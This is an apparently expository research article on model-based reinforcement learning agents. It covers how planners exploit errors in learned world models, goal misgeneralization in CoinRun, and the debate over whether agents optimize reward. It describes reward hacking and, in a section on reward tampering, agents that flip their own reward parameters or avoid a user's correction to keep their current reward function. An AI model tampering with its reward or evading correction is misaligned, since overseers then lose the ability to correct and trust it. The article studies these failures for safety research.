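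The evidence comes from only one task, on which the agent did poorly. It averaged a return of 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the small gaps may only reflect how easy low rewards are to predict. Small gaps at a return of 800 would be better evidence. Spieler and Behnke say their models may be less accurate in other environments.

### When exploitation is unavoidable

The cases above concern particular agents. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a general theory of errors in the dynamics. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy π when the environment's transitions follow *T*. A real transition model *T* and a learned one *T′* are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a task, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

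$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi)$$

The definition depends only on how the two models rank policies, so a learned model can get every value badly wrong and still be safe if it keeps the order. Even a nearly accurate model can be exploitable if it ranks some policies in the wrong order.

The main theorem is that exploitation is possible whenever the policy set contains an *open subset*, unless the model gives all policies the same value or ranks them exactly as the real environment does. An open subset means some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.

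Suppose an agent can press one of three buttons. Button A always wins a prize worth 1, B wins it half the time and C never does. The learned model is right about A and C but gives B a 40% chance of winning, so it still ranks the buttons correctly.

| Policy | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always press B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Press A 45% of the time, otherwise C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The model reverses their order, but a planner that uses it will still press A, which is also the best choice in reality. The theorem proves that a reversal exists somewhere in the set, but not that a planner will find it or that it will be large.

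At each policy, the proof compares the change in action probabilities that raises the policy's value fastest in the real environment with the one that does so in the learned model. If the two directions differ, some small change improves the policy in one and makes it worse in the other, which is a reversal. If they agree throughout an open set of policies, the environment and the model rank the policies in that set the same way. They must then rank all policies the same way, because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions can't agree in one region and differ in another.

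The theorem applies even to sets that contain only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. There is no general rule for finite sets of policies. In the example, no reversal occurs among the three policies that each press only one button, but nobody knows simple conditions that would guarantee this for other tasks.

### Reward hacking and model exploitation

The definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on a stated reward function while doing worse on the one its designers intended. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders when the transitions are held fixed.

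Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, because for any exploitable pair of transition models, some false reward function produces the same reversal in the ranking of policies in the real environment. The converse is false. Suppose the true reward function rewards pressing button 1 and the false one rewards pressing button 2. This pair of reward functions is hackable, but a dynamics error can't reverse the ranking of policies under the true reward, because that reward depends only on which button is pressed and not on where the transitions lead.

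The two problems also differ for finite sets of policies. Under mild conditions, any reward function has an imperfect substitute that is safe to optimize over the set. No such guarantee exists for transition models, partly because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

The theorem also applies, with the same exceptions, to a reward head that differs from the true reward, because the learned and true rewards are a pair of reward functions. It does not cover value heads, which can be wrong even if the rewards and transitions are exactly right, as in TD-MPC2.

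### How far ahead a model is safe

Since some reversal almost always exists, a more useful question is how large it can be. The paper calls two transition models *ε-exploitable* if they rank two policies in opposite orders and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and the predicted next-state probabilities, for any state and action. With δ = 0.01, the model is never wrong by more than one percentage point about the probability of any set of next states. For rewards between 0 and 1, no set of policies is ε-exploitable as long as

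$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead the discounted rewards still count. With a tolerance of ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 0.01, the right side is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, so the guarantee holds for discounts up to about 0.909.

MuZero in Atari and DreamerV3 use a discount of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333. With the same tolerance, δ would have to be about 0.000009, or one wrong transition in 110,000. That tolerance is stricter at the longer horizon, because 1 is 9% of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11 but only 0.3% at 333. With a 9% tolerance at both horizons, δ can be about 0.0003, still some 30 times smaller than 0.01.

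Shortening the imagined rollout doesn't help satisfy the condition, because the effective horizon depends only on the discount. The condition is hardest to satisfy with deterministic models. If both the environment and the model are deterministic, a single wrong transition anywhere makes δ equal to 1, and with a tolerance of 1 the safe horizon falls to 2.

These figures are worst cases. The bound is tight, so some pair of models reaches it, but an actual agent may be far from it. The bound also covers only dynamics errors, in environments with finitely many states and actions, and assumes the true rewards are known. It therefore can't show that MuZero or Dreamer is unsafe at its usual discount, only that an accurate dynamics model is not enough to prove it safe.

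### Short rollouts and replanning

Dynamics errors have less time to accumulate in a short rollout, but the value head must estimate more of the return. Short rollouts would have helped the VizDoom controller, which could play for thousands of steps inside the model, but they can't correct TD-MPC2's inflated values, because its plans are already only three steps long. Spieler and Behnke found that lengthening the planning horizon or adding optimization steps sometimes lowered the score, possibly because the model became inaccurate beyond its training length.

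Replanning also limits the damage. The agent carries out only the first action of its plan, observes the real result and plans again, so an imagined mistake on step 10 can't determine the real action on step 10. This works if the error disappears once the agent gets close. If the value head always overrates the same state, each new plan will lead towards it. While still training, the agent may go there, receive less than predicted and learn from it, but a frozen agent can't learn. Replanning can't correct Dreamer's actor, which acts without planning.

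### Ensembles and pessimism

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same task from different starting weights or with different samples of the data. Their predictions usually agree where data are plentiful. A *pessimistic* agent subtracts a penalty from the predicted return where the networks disagree. In the example with one familiar and nine unfamiliar actions, subtracting one standard deviation from the nine uncertain predictions reduces the agent's chance of choosing a worthless action from 79% to 19%, and subtracting two reduces it to about 1%.

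Pessimism also makes the agent reject good options. If one unfamiliar action were really worth 1.5, subtracting one standard deviation would make the agent rank it below the familiar one about 69% of the time. During training, the agent would then miss the experience that could correct its estimate. Exploration methods therefore add a bonus for uncertainty instead, as Oren and colleagues did in MuZero's search.

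Pessimism is most common when an agent learns from recorded data and can't check its predictions. MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020), for example, builds a pessimistic copy of the learned environment in which highly uncertain transitions lead to a state the agent can't leave. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) applies pessimism selectively in an agent that also collects new data. When it recomputes old plans as training targets for the policy, it favours actions with more certain returns. The policy then learns actions the model has trained on, without copying outdated plans.

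Dream-MPC uses five value heads and subtracts a penalty proportional to

$$u=\text{mean}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_5)\times\text{std}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_5)$$

with a weight of 0.01. Spieler and Behnke tested the same penalty at decision time in trained TD-MPC2 and BMPC agents.

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite (return) | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
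| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench (return) | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

The large drops on HumanoidBench come almost entirely from one of its eight tasks, Reach, where TD-MPC2 fell from 5,037 to 399 and BMPC from 4,125 to 2,279. On five of the other seven tasks, the penalty raised BMPC's score. The penalty may have outweighed the predicted return on Reach because that task has by far the largest returns in the benchmark. Under the formula, if all the values in a task are ten times as large, the mean and standard deviation each grow tenfold and the penalty grows a hundredfold. Spieler and Behnke did not test this explanation.

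Disagreement between value heads worked better as a warning than as a penalty. Spieler and Behnke gave BMPC five value heads and tested it on the running-dog task. The rank correlation between disagreement and episode return was −0.93 when the policy network acted alone, −0.88 with TD-MPC2's planner and −0.80 with Dream-MPC. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the size of the value error, between 0.46 and 0.68, so it identified bad episodes more reliably than it identified wrong values. High disagreement may partly be a consequence of failure, since a dog that has fallen over is in a position the agent rarely sees.

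### Repairing the model from preferences

Collecting data where the model is wrong would correct it, but this can be expensive or dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing people two imagined rollouts and asking which is more physically plausible. Even someone who can't control a robot can see that an object has passed through a wall. If the model gives the two rollouts the probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, training treats the chance that a person prefers the first as

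$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to a path through a wall and 0.2 to a legal path. It then predicts that a person will prefer the legal path 25% of the time. When the person prefers the legal path, training shifts probability to it from the path through the wall.

People comparing rollouts need to be asked which one is more realistic. If they are asked which is better at the task, they might choose a path through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and their label would then reinforce the model's error.

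This signal is weak. An untrained model needed about a million labels to learn as much as it did from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW uses labels more efficiently by starting its rollouts from states where an ensemble of models disagrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of mazes on 500 transitions each, then gave them 1,600 labels. The table shows how many transitions the models predicted correctly.

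| Maze | Before | Labels on random rollouts | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, labels on random rollouts made a trained model worse, while RENEW improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that such labels can overwrite transitions the model had already learned correctly.

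In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions supplied the labels, whereas human labels would contain mistakes. The experiments measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but not whether a policy trained in the repaired model did better in the real maze. An accuracy of 97.2% still leaves about one transition in 36 wrong, and a planner looks for errors that offer a shortcut. The method corrects only the dynamics. In VizDoom, a person could have pointed out that the monsters never fire, but they could not see TD-MPC2's inflated values in a picture.

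### What an inspector can see

Some signs of exploitation are visible without knowing its cause.

| Sign | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent scores far higher in the model than in reality | VizDoom: 2,086 against 193 | Requires real episodes |
| Imagined scenes lack a hazard or break a rule | Monsters that never fire | Requires readable images |
| Several value heads disagree | BMPC on the running dog | Misses errors that all the heads share |
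| The policy network does better alone than with the planner | TD-MPC2 in five environments | The planner may be weak for other reasons |
| Movements look exaggerated | TD-MPC2 on humanoid tasks | An impression, which Lin and colleagues did not measure |

The most direct sign of exploitation is a gap between the predicted return and the return the agent earns. Both returns have to be for the same policy, because a value head trained to evaluate the policy network may look accurate for that network and wrong for the planner, or the other way round. A gap that widens over training is more suspicious than a constant one.

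To find the cause of a prediction error, a researcher can replay the chosen plan in a simulator. Suppose the three-step plan from the first section, with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1, earns no reward in the simulator. The researcher encodes the real observation before the third step and predicts the reward again. If the prediction is still 1, the error is in the reward head. If it is now 0, the imagined state was wrong, so the error is in the dynamics.

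If the rewards match but the agent then collects only 1 instead of 4, the researcher applies the value head to the encoding of the real final state. A prediction of 4 suggests an error in the value head, and a prediction of 1 suggests an error in the dynamics. In Dreamer, the same test works on the actor's imagined rollouts. It should start from replayed states where the actor has recently changed its behaviour, because real experience will not yet have corrected the prediction errors that the new behaviour exploits.

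## Whether the predictors reveal the agent's target

An agent's reward and value heads can be accurate while the agent pursues something other than the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

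These agents had no world model or reward head. A reward head would have predicted their training rewards very well, and an inspector might have concluded from its predictions that the agents were pursuing coins.

### Four meanings of "target"

Researchers use "target", "goal" and "objective" for at least four different things.

| Meaning | In CoinRun | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Specified reward: what the designers pay for | 10 points for touching the coin | Read the game's code |
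| Head function: what the reward head computes for any latent state | Perhaps 10 points for reaching a wall | Give the head many latent states, including unusual ones |
| Maximized quantity: the number by which the agent picks its actions | Depends on the agent | Read the agent's action rule |
| Behavioural goal: what best explains the agent's actions in new situations | Running right | Put the agent in new situations |

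The specified reward may also differ from what the designers want, but that is a problem with the task, and inspecting the agent will not reveal it.

Identifying the behavioural goal takes some inference, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues needed an extra experiment to choose between "run right" and "run to a tall wall" as the agent's goal in CoinRun. They also proposed a formal test that compares how probable a path is for an agent that maximizes some reward function with how probable it is for a "device", a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, and a 0.07 probability for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. The test needs a list of candidate goals with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues say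 the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Scores are a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek the coin and kept running past it. It probably did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

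### Reading the target from MuZero's heads

MuZero looks like the easier case because it uses its heads at every move. The argument for reading its target from them has three premises:

1. The heads give each imagined future a predicted return.
2. MuZero picks the action with the highest predicted return.
3. An agent that picks actions by a number is pursuing what that number measures.

The premise about imagined futures is true by design, although in board games only the value head contributes.

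The premise that the agent picks the action with the highest predicted return is only roughly true, because the policy prior also drives the search. For example, suppose the search has tried two actions, A with an average predicted return of 0.6 and a prior of 5%, and B with a return of 0.5 and a prior of 95%. If these averages stay constant, B gets about nine in ten of the first 50 visits, so MuZero plays B. Under MuZero's search formula, A overtakes B only after a little over 500 simulations. In this example, MuZero would therefore choose the action favored by the prior with the 50 simulations per move it uses in Atari, and the one with the higher predicted return with the 800 it uses in board games.

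The policy prior is trained on the visit counts of earlier searches, so it partly reflects which actions earlier versions of the reward and value heads favoured. It will mostly agree with the current heads in familiar positions, but may generalize differently in unfamiliar ones, where an inspector most needs to know the agent's target.

A value is a forecast of the reward an agent will collect under a certain policy, not a preference, as the last premise assumes. Suppose a coin is worth 10 on two levels, and the agent reaches it nine times out of ten on the easy level and three times out of ten on the hard one. Ignoring the discount, an accurate value head outputs about 9 and 3, even though the agent may try equally hard to reach the coin on both levels. Distance also lowers the value. At a discount of 0.997, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 200 steps has a value of about 5.5.

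Comparing the values of two actions in the same state removes some of these differences, but a high value still doesn't show whether something is an end or a means. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. An accurate reward head would output 0 for picking up a key, while an accurate value head's output would rise.

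On new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Here a value head that still predicted high returns from collecting keys would have been a better guide to the agent's behaviour than a reward head, although its predictions of the return would have been wrong.

### Reading the target from Dreamer's heads

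Dreamer's actor picks actions without using the reward and value heads, so the argument that the heads reveal its target has to rest on how the actor was trained. Its premises are that the actor learned to raise the return predicted by the heads, and that an actor trained to raise a quantity keeps pursuing it.

The premise about training needs qualifying because the reward head and the critic kept changing while the actor learned. Earlier versions of both shaped much of the actor, but an inspector usually has only the final versions.

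The weaker premise is that the actor goes on pursuing the same quantity. Imagined rollouts start from replayed experience, so training corrects the actor only in situations close to that experience. Elsewhere, the actor's behaviour and the head's output depend on how each network generalizes, and nothing in Dreamer's training forces the two to agree.

Langosco and colleagues found such a disagreement in CoinRun. They trained their agents with PPO, in which, as in Dreamer, a critic guides an actor during training but has no part in choosing actions afterwards. They compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

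They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an actor that maximized it would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the actor kept going right through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic's predictions therefore matched neither the actor's behavior nor the designers' reward, which was for the coin.

This is the closest evidence for Dreamer, but it comes from a different kind of agent. Dreamer's actor trains on far more imagined experience than the real experience a PPO agent gets, which might bring the actor and critic into closer agreement. But the imagined rollouts would contain almost no states beyond the wall, because no replayed episode went there.

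### Moving the coin in imagination

Suppose a MuZero agent and a Dreamer agent have both trained on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. A researcher edits a screen so that the coin lies in the middle, encodes the screen, and unrolls each agent's model along two action sequences. In one, the character touches the coin. In the other, it jumps over the coin and reaches the bare wall at the end. The reward head can predict a high or low reward at each of those two moments, which gives four possible patterns.

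| At the coin | At the bare wall | What the reward head may have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | The coin pays |
| 0 | 10 | The end of the level pays |
| 10 | 10 | Either one pays |
| 0 | 0 | Only the two together pay, or the latent states are too unfamiliar |

All four patterns are consistent with a perfect fit to the training data, because the coin and the wall always appeared together.

Even if MuZero's reward head responds only to the coin, MuZero may still run past it, because its value head could have learned a different rule, for example that value rises as the wall gets closer. With the wall 100 steps away, such a value head outputs about 7.4. If the coin is 4 steps away, a search that tries the path to it finds a discounted reward of about 9.9, so MuZero will probably take the coin. If the coin is 20 steps away, a small search may never reach it, and the choice of action then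 depends on the value head, which favours the wall. Such an agent would collect coins close to its path and miss the rest.

If the reward head responds only to the wall, MuZero's search and value head both favour running right. The reward head then matches the agent's behavioural goal, and both differ from the specified reward. If the reward head responds to both the wall and the coin, MuZero should take a nearby coin and otherwise keep running right. If it responds to neither, the search finds no reward on either path, and its choice depends on the value head and the policy prior.

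Dreamer can have a prediction head that tracks the coin and an actor that runs right. In every training level, running right led to the coin, so the actor earned the full return with its simpler rule, and the head's distinction between reaching the coin and running right never changed the actor's updates. Someone who inferred from the head that Dreamer's target is the coin would therefore wrongly predict what Dreamer will do on the new level.

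The head would still help predict the effect of further training. If Dreamer collected experience on levels with moved coins, its imagined rollouts would start near those coins, the head would predict 10 for touching them, and the actor would learn to collect them. If the coin is at the end of every replayed level, the mismatch can last however long training continues.

A Dreamer whose reward head responds only to the wall would behave the same way on the new level, but its imagined training would reinforce the mistake. The reward head would have to be corrected by real rewards from levels with moved coins before imagined training could correct the actor. The reward head's output therefore distinguishes two agents that behave identically.

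One problem with this test is that the latent state may not represent the coin. In these levels the wall is enough to predict the reward, so MuZero's encoder could drop the coin. The reward head would then respond only to the wall because its input lacked the coin. Dreamer's reconstruction loss encourages its encoder to keep the coin. In either agent, a probe for the coin's position would show whether the reward head had that information.

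The dynamics function may also put the coin back at the end of the level. If the end is off screen when the rollout begins, the model has to generate it, and every level in training ended with a coin. A reward head that responds only to coins would then correctly predict 10 for the imagined scene. In Dreamer, the decoded image would show this second coin. To avoid the problem, the researcher can also test the reward head on encoded screens from a real game with a moved coin.

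An output between 0 and 10 may mean that the head is uncertain which cue matters and has split its probability between those two values. The bins would show this split.

A little variety in training would separate the explanations. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Variety helped less in mazes, where agents that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

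### A reward head that does not steer

An accurate reward head can also have no influence on the policy that gathers experience, even during training. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) built DreamerV3-based agents that explore without a task. An actor and critic for exploration learn from *intrinsic rewards*, which the agent computes itself, such as a reward for reaching states that its model predicts badly.

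The agents also have a task reward predictor, with its own actor and critic. Keller and colleagues detached this part, so training on task rewards updates neither the world model nor the exploration policy. Deleting the predictor would leave the exploring agent unchanged. Its outputs show which states earn task reward, but not why the agent goes where it does.

The predictor can still be good. Keller and colleagues tested the agents before any task practice by running the task actor, which had learned in imagination from the predicted task rewards. On 25 simulated control tasks, agents with many of the 24 intrinsic objectives did as well as agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, the best one reached 51% of the task-trained agents' performance. These scores are indirect evidence about the predictor, since they also depend on the world model, the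 critic and the actor.

So the same reward head is used to train the actor that does the task but not the actor that explores. To learn what such an agent pursues, an inspector has to find out which actor is in control. In one experiment, Keller and colleagues also trained separate heads for standing, walking and running on one world model trained on data from the standing environment. The world model alone therefore doesn't determine a target.

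The separation applies only to the exploration phase. When the agents later practised a task, Keller and colleagues let learning signals from the new task reward head update the world model, as in ordinary Dreamer.

Information can also flow in only one direction within a network. In the Dreamer 4 reproduction in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, the reward and policy heads read from dedicated "agent tokens". These tokens can attend to everything else in the model, but the image and action tokens can't attend to them. The reward head's computation at a given step therefore can't change the imagined scene, though it could still affect behaviour if an actor trained on its predictions.

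### Whether trained agents optimize reward

AI safety researchers have debated the more general question of whether reinforcement learning produces agents that try to get reward. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* grew out of a dispute between Alex Turner, who argues that trained agents usually don't optimize reward, and the writer Gwern, who thinks that agents trained with a broad range of algorithms do.

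Turner's argument starts from the role of reward in an algorithm such as PPO, where it scales an update that makes the preceding actions more likely and so strengthens whatever computations led to them. If a robot earns reward for putting away trash, training strengthens its routines for recognizing and moving trash. The robot need not represent reward at all, let alone prefer getting reward to having a clean room.

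Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't change this, because it also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training. In CoinRun, that includes touching the coin, reaching the wall and running right. He limited the original argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy directly without a world model.

Gwern replies that in planning agents such as AlphaZero, the whole system optimizes the reward. A tree search that looks far enough ahead corrects mistakes in the value network, because it eventually reaches finished games and their true results. Gwern sees the network as a store of earlier search results. As evidence, Gwern points to Go and chess programs that give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, to make a win more certain. These programs are rewarded only for winning, and their search overrides rules of thumb such as "capture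 pieces".

Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward. He denies that AlphaZero is such a system, because it relies on a learned evaluation of positions a few moves ahead. Others take a middle position and say that the planner maximizes its learned value function, which may or may not approach the true reward, depending on the algorithm and on how much of the environment the agent can explore.

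The middle position fits MuZero best. Gwern's argument depends on a search that reaches true outcomes, which AlphaZero's can because it has the rules. MuZero's search uses only predicted rewards. With unlimited simulations, it would find the best actions in its learned model, but any errors in the model or the heads would remain. It maximizes predicted return, which probably stays close to winning in Go but may not in a CoinRun level where the coin has been moved.

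Turner's argument also applies to Dreamer's actor, with one change. Dreamer updates the actor much as policy-gradient methods do, but it computes the return from imagined trajectories, so the updates strengthen behaviour that preceded high *predicted* reward. The actor need not represent reward, even if the reward head represents it perfectly.

Seth Herd, who answered the forum question, thinks Turner's conclusion fails for the agents that matter most. He divides agents into those that act from trained habit and those that predict outcomes and choose among them. He expects capable agents of the second kind to optimize reward more strictly than people do. By this division, a trained Dreamer agent acts from habit and MuZero chooses by prediction, although both have a world model. Herd's case rests on theory and informal observations about people, and he says it isn't the empirical answer the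 questioner asked for.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. In Go, an agent gets reward only by winning, so an agent that wanted the reward signal and an agent that wanted to win would play the same moves, and their value heads would give the same outputs. Distinguishing the two agents requires an environment in which an agent can get the reward without doing the task.

### Agents that judge plans by their current reward function

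Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such an environment. In a small grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The intended task is to bring diamonds. At each step, the agent receives

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

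At first, the two parameters wrongly reward rocks and penalize diamonds. Each parameter has a tile on the grid, and stepping on that tile switches the parameter between −1 and +1. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters.

An ordinary reward maximizer does best by setting both parameters to +1 and then collecting everything. Everitt and colleagues compare this approach with *current-RF optimization* (RF means reward function), an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. An agent that uses it imagines future states and evaluates them with its current reward function. It gains nothing by making a later reward function more generous, because it doesn't use that function to evaluate its plan.

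The agent may still want to preserve its present reward function. If it expects a changed function to make it act differently later, it will avoid the user. An agent that plans as if its current function will guide all its future actions has no reason to avoid the user or seek the tiles.

| Agent | What it does | Reward received per step | Reward by the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Sets both parameters to +1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
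| Current-RF agent that foresees its own change | Avoids the user, collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-RF agent that ignores it | Lets the user correct the parameters, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The reward heads in MuZero and Dreamer learn to predict the reward that the agent will *receive*, so judging imagined futures with an existing head does not make them current-RF agents. If the replay buffer contains episodes in which the agent switched the diamond parameter and then earned points for a diamond, a good reward head will learn to predict reward for diamonds after the switch. MuZero would then have a reason to plan the switch, as an ordinary reward maximizer would.

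An inspector can test this as with the coin, by having the model simulate bringing a diamond to an empty goal area, once with the parameter at its initial setting and once after a simulated step onto the tile. Outputs of −1 and then +1 mean the head predicts the effects of tampering. Outputs of −1 both times mean the head applies the initial rule to future states, or that its training data never included the switch.

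Everitt and colleagues derive their results from causal diagrams, which can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't show that an agent will tamper. Their guarantees also assume, for example, that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the environment. The outcomes in the table are for optimal agents, and a trained MuZero or Dreamer may never discover what the tiles do.

### Editing a head and watching the agent

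The most direct way to test whether a head drives an agent's behaviour is to change only that head and see what the agent does.

For MuZero, a researcher could change the reward head's output for touching the coin from 10 to 0, then run the original and edited agents on the same levels without further training. As a control, the researcher could make an equally large edit to the output for touching an irrelevant object. If the edited agent stops going to the coin and the control agent still goes there, the reward head was steering the agent to the coin. If the edited agent still goes to the coin, the prior or the value head may be steering it instead.

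The value head needs the same edit. If the coin is just beyond the search's reach, the value head still predicts nearly 10 points from it, and changing only the reward head will have no effect until the agent gets closer. The researcher should record the visit counts as well as the moves, because the prior can hide a small shift in the search.

Editing one of Dreamer's prediction heads does not change how the trained agent acts. The useful experiment is to freeze the world model, edit the reward head, and train a new actor and critic in imagination. This needs a control actor trained the same way with the unedited head, because Lu and colleagues found that new policies trained in frozen world models often play far worse than the originals. A difference between the two new actors would show how the reward head can influence a policy through training, but only the original actor's behaviour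 can reveal what that actor pursues.

*Model editing* offers ways to make such local changes. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, GRACE, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and stores corrections separately. When a new input resembles one with a stored correction, that correction changes the output. The 2026 paper applies a local correction to a reward function, which a policy then optimizes. This is close to the Dreamer version of the test, but its purpose is to repair the reward, not to find out what an existing agent pursues. The paper also warns that an edit can add requirements that conflict with the training data.

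Several experiments have partly tested whether the predictors reveal the agent's target. When He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value head inside the search, planning no longer beat the prior in Breakout. This shows that the value head affected the agent's moves, but it doesn't show what the head made the agent pursue. When Lee and colleagues changed the rewards used to train Dreamer's reward head, the agent's behaviour changed. Keller and colleagues came closest to the Dreamer test by using separate reward heads on the same world model to train actors to stand, walk and run, but they fitted new heads rather than editing a trained one.

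*RolloutFaith* (2026) compared twelve tools for changing DreamerV3's internal representations in Crafter, and measured what it calls the semantic gain after eight steps. For eleven of the tools, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The exception, RAP, had a gain of 0.74 percentage points, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.51. These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, so even RAP's gain is uncertain.

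A reward head should be easier to edit than a latent state, because the researcher knows what the head's output means. But if an edited agent behaves as before, the edit may have failed. The researcher therefore has to check that the head gives the new output on the latent states that MuZero's search or Dreamer's rollouts reach, not only on the screens used to design the edit.
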